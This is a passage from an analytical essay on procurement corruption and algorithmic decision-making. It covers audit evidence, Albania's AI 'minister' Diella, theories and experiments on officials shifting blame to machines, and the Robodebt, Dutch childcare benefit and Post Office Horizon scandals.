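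Audits have weaknesses too. They did not reduce mismanagement in Brazil, which fits the Italian distinction, since fear of prison doesn't make officials more competent. Audits may also deter senior officials less than mayors. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that high-level bureaucrats stayed in their posts after the Brazilian audits even when the auditors had strong evidence of corruption. Audits can also drive officials away from the cleaner procedure, the open auction. Szucs cites work by Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz in which rigorous audits made buyers more likely to use high-discretion procedures, perhaps because an open auction has more rules that an auditor could find broken.

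All of this can be done without a machine that makes decisions. The Brazilian lottery reduced corruption somewhat by raising the expected punishment in the bribery bargain, even though the official kept the same power over the result.

### ALICE, Rosie and the use of a warning

Brazil has also tried software that flags suspicious cases and leaves the decision to people. ALICE, a tool used at the federal audit court, scans tender notices and alerts auditors to possible irregularities. Rosie, a bot that volunteers built for the civic project Serenata de Amor, searched the expense claims of members of the lower house of congress and posted doubtful ones on social media.

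The number of alerts is a poor measure of such tools, because a program that is often wrong can produce thousands. A better measure is how many alerts lead an auditor to open a file, an authority to correct a tender, a politician to repay money or a court to punish somebody.

A hypothetical example shows how a flagging program could help auditors without awarding any contracts itself. Suppose officials have rigged 50 of 1,000 tenders, and the program flags 80 percent of the rigged ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the honest ones. That makes 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about 70 percent of the flagged tenders are honest. Auditors with time to examine only 45 tenders would come across about two rigged ones if they chose at random from all the tenders, and about 13 if they chose at random from the flagged ones. The program would make the same staff roughly six times as likely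 to catch a given fraud.

ALICE and Rosie differ most in who receives their warnings. ALICE's go to auditors, whose job is to question public bodies. Rosie's went to members of the public, who could embarrass a politician but could not compel an answer. If the Brazilian audit results are any guide, embarrassment will have a limited effect without the threat of prosecution. But Rosie dealt with spending on lunches and petrol, where voters can judge a receipt for themselves and get angry about it much more easily than about a change in the weights used to score tenders.

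Random audits have one advantage over audits of tenders flagged by a program, because nobody can prepare for them. Once firms learn that a program looks for bids with identical spelling mistakes, they will correct the mistakes. An audit office could spend most of its time on flagged tenders and the rest on tenders drawn at random. The random audits would deter firms that had learned to avoid the flags, and would show how much fraud the program was missing.

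### Automation, publicity and punishment

The Indonesian comparison is the best evidence that automation helps by itself, but it covers only access to the competition, so it is not evidence on whether software should score the bids. The Hungarian and Czech studies concern officials' freedom to choose bidders. An AI evaluator that only ranked the firms an official had invited would leave that freedom intact.

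The effect of publicity is harder to isolate. Avis and colleagues cite research by Di Tella and Schargrodsky on hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the prices of standard supplies fell by 15 percent after the government began to circulate what each hospital paid. This happened during a crackdown on corruption, so buyers also had reason to fear punishment. In the Brazilian towns, too, news of a neighbour's audit presumably worked by reminding the mayor that he might be audited. Much of publicity's effect seems to come from making punishment more likely, so it may do little where officials are never punished.

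The evidence that punishment reduces corruption is the strongest, because lotteries determined who was audited. It also gives the least support to the claim that AI officials cannot be corrupted, since it concerns human officials who kept their discretion and behaved better because they feared punishment.

This leaves open whether an AI evaluator would add anything to electronic tendering, open files and a credible risk of audit, but a trial could test it. The government would keep electronic tendering everywhere, use ordinary software for the price calculations, and randomly assign each contracting authority to one of four arrangements.

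| Who judges quality | Full file published | Chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | No | As now |
| Committee | Yes | As now |
| Committee | Yes | 20 percent |
| AI evaluator | Yes | 20 percent |

Each row changes one thing from the row above it. The difference between the last two rows is what the evaluator adds, because the committees in the third row face the same publicity and the same auditors. A government that replaced its present committees with an AI evaluator, published everything and hired more auditors all at once would be comparing the last row with the first. It could then credit the AI with a result that an ordinary committee would have matched under the same publicity and auditing.

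The lottery should assign whole authorities, not single tenders. If an authority had some tenders in each arrangement, an official could save his favours for the ones that a committee would judge. Authorities should also know their arrangement well before they write their tender documents. Critics say that corruption will move to the specifications and weights, and the trial can test this only if officials write them after learning their arrangement.

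For the same reason, the researchers would have to count all of an authority's purchases, including emergency contracts and those just under the legal limit. They would look for the kind of clustering that Szucs found and track how often connected firms win. They would use the final payment rather than the price at the award. In the Indian road data, the average payment on finished projects was about 46 percent above the average contract value. Randomly assigned inspectors from elsewhere would grade the work.

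Asking firms about bribes would be much cheaper, but their answers can't be trusted. In one Indonesian survey that Lewis-Faupel and colleagues cite, 38 percent of firms that had sought a government contract said firms like theirs made informal payments, worth 1.8 percent of the contract on average. In another, 93 percent of respondents thought their own firm had paid bribes at some time, and nearly all put the typical bribe above 10 percent.

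The trial would have to be large. Suppose final prices vary around the official estimate with a standard deviation of 25 percent, and the government wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a saving of 3 percent at the usual level of significance. If tenders were independent, each arrangement would need

n ≈ 15.7 × (0.25 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,090 tenders

But tenders from the same authority resemble each other, so each adds less information. With 20 tenders per authority and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of tenders needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 3,200 from 158 authorities for each arrangement. Testing all four arrangements would take more than 600 authorities. A small country might test only the last two, join with its neighbours, or aim to detect only a larger saving. Detecting a saving of 6 percent, about the cost of favouritism in the Czech contracts, would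 take a quarter as many authorities.

If the evaluator led to lower final payments, work at least as good and fewer wins for connected firms, with no rise in direct purchases, its supporters would have the evidence they now lack. If it did no better than committees given the same publicity and audits, the money would be better spent on auditors. When Albania does bring AI into procurement, it will presumably start with some authorities before others, and it could choose which go first by lottery at almost no cost.

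## How an official can put blame on a machine, and whether the public accepts it

After Diella's speech to parliament in September 2025, Gazment Bardhi, head of the opposition Democratic Party's parliamentary group, called the system "a virtual façade to hide this government's gigantic daily thefts". bne IntelliNews' *Albanian PM’s presentation of AI ‘minister’ to MPs ends in chaos* (2025) reports that Flamur Noka, another opposition member, wrote on Facebook that Rama was trying to "steal taxpayers' money without being held legally responsible".

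Noka's accusation concerns who takes the blame after people find out about a theft, whereas a façade would stop them from finding out. BiEPAG's *Albania's AI Minister dilemma* (2025), a commentary by an editor in Tirana, describes how the government could present Diella's results as objective mathematics or blame an "algorithmic glitch". These excuses contradict each other, but officials would need them at different times. They could praise the system's objectivity while an award stood and blame a glitch after a court annulled it.

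Neither politician offered evidence that anyone had used Diella this way, and Diella is not known to have awarded a contract that anyone could blame on it. For now the objection is a prediction about what officials would do with such a system. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, went further and called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, but the charges against AKSHI's leaders do not include embezzlement.

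### The attraction of having no choice

R. Kent Weaver, an American political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. The methods he listed include passing a decision to somebody else, finding a scapegoat, and giving up one's own freedom to choose. For example, a government that ties pensions to prices by a formula no longer has to vote for a small increase each year and defend it to pensioners.

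In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, grouped methods of avoiding blame by what officials say about a decision, whom they formally put in charge of it, and what procedure they use to reach it. The prime minister can use an AI minister in all three ways, by describing it as neutral, giving it the post, and replacing a committee's judgment with a score. Wenzelburger's *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy* examines blame avoidance and algorithms in American criminal justice.

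This complicates the case for AI officials. In Klitgaard's formula, corruption falls when officials lose discretion. But an official without discretion also has a valid excuse, because he could not have changed the result. The more discretion a system takes from a tender committee, the more believable the committee's excuse is, and the more it matters whether anyone questions the people who set up the system.

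### Where the blame can go

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers make convenient scapegoats. When a bank clerk tells a customer that the computer made a mistake, the conversation usually ends there, even though people wrote the program, entered the data and decided to rely on both. Nissenbaum added that people tend to accept bugs as inevitable, and that when many people contribute to a system, each can blame the others. If Diella scored a tender, AKSHI, OpenAI, Microsoft and the ministry could each do the same, since the score might depend on AKSHI's scripts, OpenAI's model, Microsoft's servers and the ministry's criteria.

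In Nissenbaum's scapegoat cases, a person is still at fault. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes there may be no such person. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning after its release may do something that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted, and then nobody seems to meet those conditions. The argument is weaker when a government puts an unpredictable system in charge of road contracts. The government can foresee that some awards will be bad, even if it can't foresee which ones, and it chose to use the system anyway.

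People may want to punish someone even when nobody deserves it, a mismatch that the philosopher John Danaher called the retribution gap. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) see a possible example in Arizona. After a self-driving car killed a woman there, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, people attacked self-driving cars and harassed their passengers, who had nothing to do with her death.

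The theory closest to Noka's accusation is agency laundering. Money launderers mix illegal cash with the takings of an honest shop. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, argue that people can hide their own part in a decision in a similar way, by mixing it with a process that looks respectable. In their definition, a person launders agency when five conditions hold:

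1. The person is morally responsible for some area, such as a university department's courses.
2. The person gives another person, body or process a part in causing what happens there.
3. The person presents that other party as neutral, reliable or otherwise trustworthy.
4. This obscures how much the person caused.
5. As a result, the person fails to account properly for what happened.

In their example, a head of department wants to abolish a subject and appoints a committee of colleagues he knows want to abolish it too. When the subject's supporters complain, he says that the committee decided. If he instead appoints a committee because he believes in democratic decisions, while knowing that any committee would vote the same way, the subject still disappears. But he can honestly explain why he appointed the committee, so this is not laundering.

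By this definition, a government does nothing wrong merely by letting a machine decide tenders. If it named the people who wrote the criteria, let losing bidders question them, and published their reasons, the fifth condition would not be met, even if the government claimed the machine was neutral.

Rubel and colleagues find all five conditions in the public schools of Houston, Texas, which used a statistical program to identify ineffective teachers and dismissed some of them. The school district defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Even if it was, that did not address the teachers' complaint, because many things besides the teacher affect a pupil's progress. The teachers could not easily check their scores, since the only way to recalculate one was to recalculate them all.

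Blame can also fall on a junior employee, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In an automated system, an operator with little real control can absorb the blame and protect the system and the organization behind it. In a tender office, the operator might be a clerk who approved 300 rankings in a week because her manager expected her to.

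Requiring a human to check every output can make it easier to shift blame. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) gives the example of the Austrian employment service, which used an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers should get. The agency praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that describes its algorithm in both ways can credit the algorithm when a case goes well and blame the caseworker when a case goes badly.

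### How the shield works, and what a title adds

An official who wants to blame a system for a decision has to choose the system, call it neutral, let it decide, cite it when somebody objects, and promise to repair it. The health ministry official who wanted firm B to build the hospital wing kept out firm A by requiring bidders to have built three hospital buildings in the past five years. If the program that applies this rule is also a minister, most of those five steps become easier.

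The exception is the choice of system. A ministry can buy scoring software without press coverage, whereas Diella's appointment made news around the world. But most of the attention went to the avatar, and parliament voted on the cabinet without establishing who would write the criteria for a tender.

A program's neutrality impresses people more when the program is called a minister. The claim that it has no relatives to favour sounds like an achievement only when people picture it in a job held by humans who do. The post also gave the government an occasion to make the claim. DW reported that the avatar asked members of parliament to "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function". Members would have learned more about how it functions from a list of its scoring weights.

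Next, the official steps back and lets the system produce the result. Officials often follow recommendations from systems that have no title. When Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, she found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in marginal cases. She suggests that judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. A title also gives the system rank, so a procurement officer who would question a spreadsheet as part of her job must challenge a superior if the system is called a minister.

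When firm A complains, the official cites the system. OneZero's *Black-Box Algorithms Shouldn’t Decide Who Gets a Vaccine* criticized decision-makers who had blamed a "complex algorithm" after a vaccine plan did not properly account for the hospital workers who change dirty sheets and clean bedpans. The fault lay with the people who had designed the plan. Calling the system a minister probably helps the official most at this point. "Our software ranked B first" leads people to ask who set up the software, while "The minister awarded the contract to B" sounds like a complete explanation, because people are used to ministers who make decisions and answer for them.

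If firm A persists, the official can pass off the favour to B as a software fault by announcing that the eligibility rules contained an error and that the next version will correct it. Firm A may bid next time, but B keeps the hospital contract, and nobody has explained why the rule was there.

A government can also dismiss a minister, which it cannot do with a tool. Dismissal penalizes a human minister, who loses a salary and perhaps a career. Rama could dismiss Diella and appoint an avatar with a different face and the same software. This might satisfy some of the public's wish to see somebody punished, although no person would have faced any of the consequences that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

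### What people ask a machine to do for them

A machine can shield officials from their own consciences as well as from public blame. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated more when they could give a program a vague goal. The researchers' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and a vague instruction lets them profit from cheating without spelling it out. The experiments measured how honestly people delegated and did not test whether others would have blamed them less.

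Two of their less prominent results count against the idea that people are especially tempted to cheat through machines. In one, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person and for a language model, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked the model to cheat more on the die rolls. In the other, participants had to declare money they had earned for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 percent, a real but small difference. A minister who can hint to a human subordinate that B is a reliable firm may already have most of the deniability he needs.

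When people could choose whether to delegate, about half reported their own die rolls. After trying both ways, 74 percent said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reported an experiment in which advice written by GPT-2, an early language model, made people lie more about die rolls, even when they knew a machine had written it. The researchers suggested that people can shift some of the moral blame onto an AI adviser. Others may not accept that excuse, even if it satisfies the person making it.

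### Whether other people accept the excuse

Feier and colleagues tested this with 149 people at a German university in 2019. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. For some the agent was another person in the room, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did. For each possible outcome, participants then said how much they would raise or lower the pay of the person who had made this choice for them, up to a limit of €4. The table shows the average change, in points worth 10 cents each.

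| Outcome | Agent was a person | Agent was an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Success with own answers | +20.3 | +23.8 |
| Success after delegating | +20.9 | +27.0 |
| Failure with own answers | +7.3 | +8.5 |
| Failure after delegating | +8.3 | +13.0 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm got 4.4 points more than people who had relied on their own answers (p = 0.041). Those who had delegated to a person got only one point more, a difference that could easily be chance. After a success, delegators got as much credit as people who had relied on their own answers, so a delegator could keep the praise and escape some of the penalty.

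This evidence is weaker than it looks. The claim that a machine protects people better than a human agent depends on the difference between the table's columns, but the researchers tested each column separately. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that difference is 3.5 points with a p-value of about 0.2, so it may well be due to chance. The sums were also small, and the average participant rewarded even the people who had failed, so avoiding punishment meant getting a bonus of €1.30 instead of 85 cents.

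Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy used a case much closer to government and three samples of Americans, totaling about 4,200 people. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge had decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised for or against probation. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge.

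In the first two samples, judges who followed an algorithm's advice received slightly more blame than judges who decided alone, by 9 percent of the length of the scale. For judges who went against its advice to jail the driver, the difference was 6 percent. In the third sample, the differences were in the same direction but small enough to be chance. Advice from an algorithm protected judges from blame no better than advice from a probation officer.

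Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce how much they blamed the judge. An official who points to the software may get it blamed too without being blamed any less himself.

The third sample offers a possible explanation. Participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to think he should have relied on his own judgment, and those who thought so blamed him more. One of them wrote that judges "hold the office". The researchers acknowledge that this pattern could have other causes, but it suggests that an official who blames a system may seem to have failed to do his job.

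Among participants who read that the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, those with the most trust in experts blamed him about 33 percent more than those with the least. An official whose superiors trust the system could reasonably conclude that agreeing with it is safer than overruling it, even if the public as a whole would not reward him for agreeing.

### Newer experiments on public bodies

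*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) noted that little was known about how AI affects people's decisions to punish. Newer work on governments has not settled the question. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) described government errors to 1,098 Chinese citizens, who assigned less blame when AI had made the decision or helped to make it. Blame rose when the descriptions included information about how deserving the victims were. That may matter for tenders, where the victims are usually a company that lost the bid and taxpayers who each lose a few cents.

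In a preregistered Dutch experiment with 2,483 participants, also from 2025, however, people held public organizations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff. They held an organization more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside firm had. A government that wanted to avoid blame would therefore do better to buy its system than to build it. AKSHI wrote Diella's scripts but uses OpenAI's models, so after a bad award it could emphasize whichever of these facts helped it more.

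### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much control the person in each experiment kept. Feier's participants handed the whole task to an agent and could not correct it, while the American judge heard advice and then made a decision that was legally his. People seem to blame the judge for using bad advice, and they may be more forgiving when the machine did all the work. If that is right, an AI minister that really awarded contracts would protect officials from blame better than one that only advised, because nobody else would have made the final decision.

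The experiments also made different comparisons. Feier and colleagues compared delegating with doing the work oneself, while the Dutch researchers compared discrimination by an algorithm with discrimination by human staff, so their results do not contradict each other. The harm ranged from a lost bonus to a death, and people may look harder for someone to blame when the harm is serious. The samples came from countries where people may expect quite different things of their governments.

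The order in which people think about humans and machines can change their answers. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants who thought about AI first became more critical of human decision-makers, while those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters worried less about discrimination by AI. Rama's argument for Diella tends to put people in the same position as the second group, because he talks about cousins before he presents a machine without relatives.

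None of these experiments dealt with theft, which limits what they can show about corruption. The judge in the American experiment had made an honest mistake, and participants had no reason to suspect anything else. A corrupt official, by contrast, wants people to believe that a favour was an error. They might then hold him fully responsible for the error but still treat him far more gently than a thief. An algorithm could therefore give a corrupt official a good deal of protection even if it gives none to a judge who made an honest mistake.

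The participants also learned at once what had happened and who had done it. In the scandals over Robodebt in Australia, childcare benefits in the Netherlands and the Post Office's Horizon system in Britain, those facts took years to emerge.

The effect of giving a machine an official title is also untested. Feier and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithm no name, voice or face, because people may be more willing to blame a machine if they see a mind in it. They expected that a more human-like agent could change their results a lot, and Diella has a name, a voice, a face and a seat in the cabinet.

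An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers could describe the same suspicious contract to three groups of Albanians, telling one group that a human minister awarded it, another that a piece of software did, and the third that an AI minister with a name and a face did. They would ask each group how much it blamed the prime minister and the agency, and whether it suspected a favour. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, about 565 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

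### Whether an AI minister exposes the leader who appointed it

Defenders of the title can reply that it does little to protect Rama from blame. He announced Diella himself, gave the avatar his own speaking time, and holds direct responsibility for it under the president's decree. A scapegoat works best when people can believe it acted independently. A human minister has his own career, opinions and enemies, so a prime minister can say with some plausibility that the minister betrayed his trust. Rama would find it hard to say this about software he has jokingly called his loyal daughter.

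Bardhi's accusation supports this reply, because calling Diella a façade for the government's thefts blames the government. BiEPAG's commentary calls Diella Rama's "personal doll", which also implies that Rama is responsible. Diella's title as minister also seems to have drawn attention to the case against AKSHI's leaders. Newspapers in South America would not normally cover rigged tenders for server maintenance in Albania, but several foreign reports presented the case as a scandal about the agency behind the AI minister. Putting AKSHI's chatbot in the cabinet was therefore a poor way to keep people from looking at the agency, if that was Rama's aim.

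The opposition was never likely to accept the excuse, however. Voters who support the government or have no strong view of it matter more, and nobody has measured how they would react. A leader's supporters may welcome any explanation that lets them keep supporting him.

The reply also covers only the prime minister, and only scandals big enough to reach him. Public attention to Rama does not reveal who wrote a five-year rule in a health ministry, and he could truthfully say he knew nothing about it. A firm that loses a €300,000 contract for school desks will get a letter with a score on it from a procurement officer, who can also truthfully say she did not choose the criteria. The firm will not get to question the prime minister.

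## Where blame landed in three scandals over automated systems

Authorities in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain wrongly accused people based on automated systems, and it took years for anyone to admit it. The Australian and Dutch admissions came about five years after the first clear warnings, and the British one came after nineteen years.

Scandals in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands provide the best evidence on whether automation protects officials from blame in practice, because inquiries in all three countries could question ministers or executives under oath and read their internal papers. None of the scandals was about bribery, and none of the systems had a human likeness or an official title. Only the Dutch tax authority used machine learning. Australia's Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and the British Post Office's Horizon was ordinary accounting software.

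### How Robodebt produced false debts

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traced the scheme to the Department of Human Services, which proposed in 2015 to use income averaging to look for overpayments as far back as 2010–11. The department took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the period the employer had listed, often the whole year, and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight.

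Suppose a woman has no work from July to December and receives A$550 a fortnight in benefit. She correctly declares no earnings. In January she finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights to the end of June, when the Australian tax year ends. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000. Averaging them over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

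Under simplified benefit rules, she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above A$100. If she earned A$1,000, she would be entitled to only A$100 of benefit, so the program calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, when in fact she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate only for people whose income hardly changes during the year, and people who move on and off unemployment benefit are among the least likely to have a steady income. A recipient could correct the figure with old payslips if she still had them and her employer still existed, but otherwise the debt stood. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the notices went out without human oversight. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and at its peak the automated scheme began looking into about that many every week.

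### Who knew, and what happened to them

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not appear consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention averaging or any need for new legislation. Kathryn Campbell, who then headed the Department of Human Services, called this an oversight. InQueensland (2023) reported that the Royal Commission instead found that she had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because the minister, Scott Morrison, wanted to pursue the plan.

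The government had several later chances to stop. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and other recipients never heard of them. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised.

Meanwhile, recipients took the blame. In December 2016 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, warned on television that the government would track down people with welfare debts and that some might end up in prison.

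The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologized in June 2020, and the government cut all debts based on averaging to zero, according to a case summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). Published totals vary because some count debts and others count payments. Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, while The New Daily (2023) reported that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

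The 2020 settlement was nominally worth A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, money the government had never been entitled to. Only about A$112 million was compensation, less than A$300 a person. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

The Royal Commission's report of July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the commission also said elements of misfeasance in public office appeared to exist. Misfeasance is a civil wrong in which an official knowingly misuses public power and harms somebody. A sealed chapter named the people the commissioner wanted other bodies to investigate. The government released the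 chapter almost two and a half years later, and Canberra Daily reported that it referred Morrison to the National Anti-Corruption Commission over the allegation that he had knowingly allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison has rejected the findings against him and says he relied on his department's advice that the scheme needed no new law.

The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate any of the six people referred to it, arguing that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose sanctions. In a statement reprinted in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, it also mentioned the "oppression" of subjecting people to repeated investigations. Jones pointed out another difficulty, which was that the head of the commission knew Campbell from the Army Reserve. The head had delegated the decision to a deputy, but the commission's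 inspector later found that he had not kept far enough away from the matter, and the commission reopened it.

The second investigation heard 39 witnesses in private and produced a 445-page report. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* describes the result as all but exonerating Morrison and Campbell. The article is a hostile opinion piece, but a critic who regrets that result has little reason to exaggerate how lenient the commission was towards them.

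The public service did punish some of its own officials. By September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission had found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the code of conduct. The possible sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*, but they applied only to people still in the public service. Campbell had resigned from a senior defence post in July 2023, soon after the Royal Commission reported.

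### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and the tax authority settles the exact amount later. In 2013, politicians demanded tougher checks in response to news that organized gangs had claimed Dutch benefits on behalf of Bulgarians. The same year, the authority began using a risk classification model to choose which claims to examine.

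*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the model worked. Developers trained it on earlier claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new claim a score between 0 and 1, and staff examined the highest-scoring claims without seeing why they had scored high. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was discriminatory and unlawful, since a parent's right to the benefit depended on lawful residence, not nationality.

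A model of this kind can make an existing suspicion look like a fact. Suppose one in ten claims by both Dutch and foreign parents contains an error, but inspectors check 30 percent of the foreign parents' claims and 10 percent of the Dutch parents' claims. They will find errors in 3 percent of all claims by foreign parents and 1 percent of those by Dutch parents. If developers then count every unchecked claim as correct, the model will rate foreign parents as three times as risky.

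The score only started an investigation; it was the repayment rule that ruined families. A parent with childcare costs of €12,000 might receive €10,000 in benefit and have to pay the other €2,000 herself. If she could prove she had paid €1,500 of her share but not the rest, she would have owed around €400 under a proportionate rule. The tax authority reclaimed all €10,000. Its officials read the law as giving a parent either the full benefit or nothing, ministers defended that reading, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld it until October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

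A flawless risk model would still have led to injustice, because parents who had made small mistakes would have faced the same repayment rule. Many victims came to the authority's attention without being flagged by the model. In an early case, in 2014, officials suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of several hundred families who used it. Officials, ministers and judges kept the repayment rule in place, and calling the affair an algorithm scandal leaves out their role.

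A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began contesting the Eindhoven cases in 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of these families. That same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text.

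The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, admitted in 2019 that the authority had wronged parents, and he resigned that December. A year later a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, the most dramatic penalty in any of the three countries, but an election was already scheduled for two months later. Rutte's party won it, and he remained prime minister until 2024.

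The finance ministry reported its own tax authority to the public prosecutor, who decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal case. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, a payment from one part of the state to another.

The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000. About 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 the authorities had recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims, many of whom were still waiting for a decision on their remaining losses. In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensating them.

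### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices, and their contracts made them cover any shortfall in their branch's accounts. The state-owned Post Office was using Fujitsu's Horizon software across the country by 1999, although errors had appeared as early as 1996, according to Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026).

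A bug could create a shortfall in the accounts without any money going missing. In 2015, in a case connected with the Dalmellington branch in Scotland, Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash delivery four times. According to the accounts, the branch should then have held £32,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short.

The law of England and Wales made such figures hard to contest. Until Parliament repealed it in 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. From then on, courts presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the presumption questionable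 from the start because it rested on incorrect conclusions by the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales.

The presumption sounds sensible, since computers do add up correctly nearly all the time. But the Post Office did not pick branches at random to prosecute. It picked those where the accounts failed to balance, and the software's mistakes were concentrated among them. Suppose there are 12,000 branches, the software creates a large false shortfall in one branch in 1,000 each year, and one subpostmaster in 400 steals. That makes 12 false shortfalls and 30 thefts. The software works properly in 99.9 percent of branches, yet 29 percent of the subpostmasters with money missing are innocent. (These rates are invented, and Horizon's true error rate may have been higher or lower.)

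A defendant could in principle rebut the presumption by pointing to a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have revealed one. Seema Misra's lawyers asked the court several times to halt her case because they had not received enough of Horizon's data. The trial went ahead in 2010, the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Post Office also told many subpostmasters who reported problems that nobody else was having them.

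City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted on Horizon evidence, that only 50 to 60 of them were not convicted, and that 236 went to prison. The Post Office brought most of these cases itself as a private prosecutor, so it vouched for the software while also being the accuser and the alleged victim.

In December 2019 the Post Office settled a group claim by more than 500 subpostmasters for £58 million and apologized. Most of the money went on legal costs. Days later the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could have caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions together in April 2021. Most of the others still stood in January 2024, when a television drama about the scandal drew millions of viewers. Parliament then passed a law that quashed convictions in bulk. The Justice Gap's *1,500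 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) puts the number quashed under that law at 611.

### What the inquiry and the police have done

A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, heard 298 witnesses, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, dealt mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation. It also found that some employees, both senior and less senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make mistakes, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", in a passage quoted by Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*. Williams had not published his final report by the end of November 2026.

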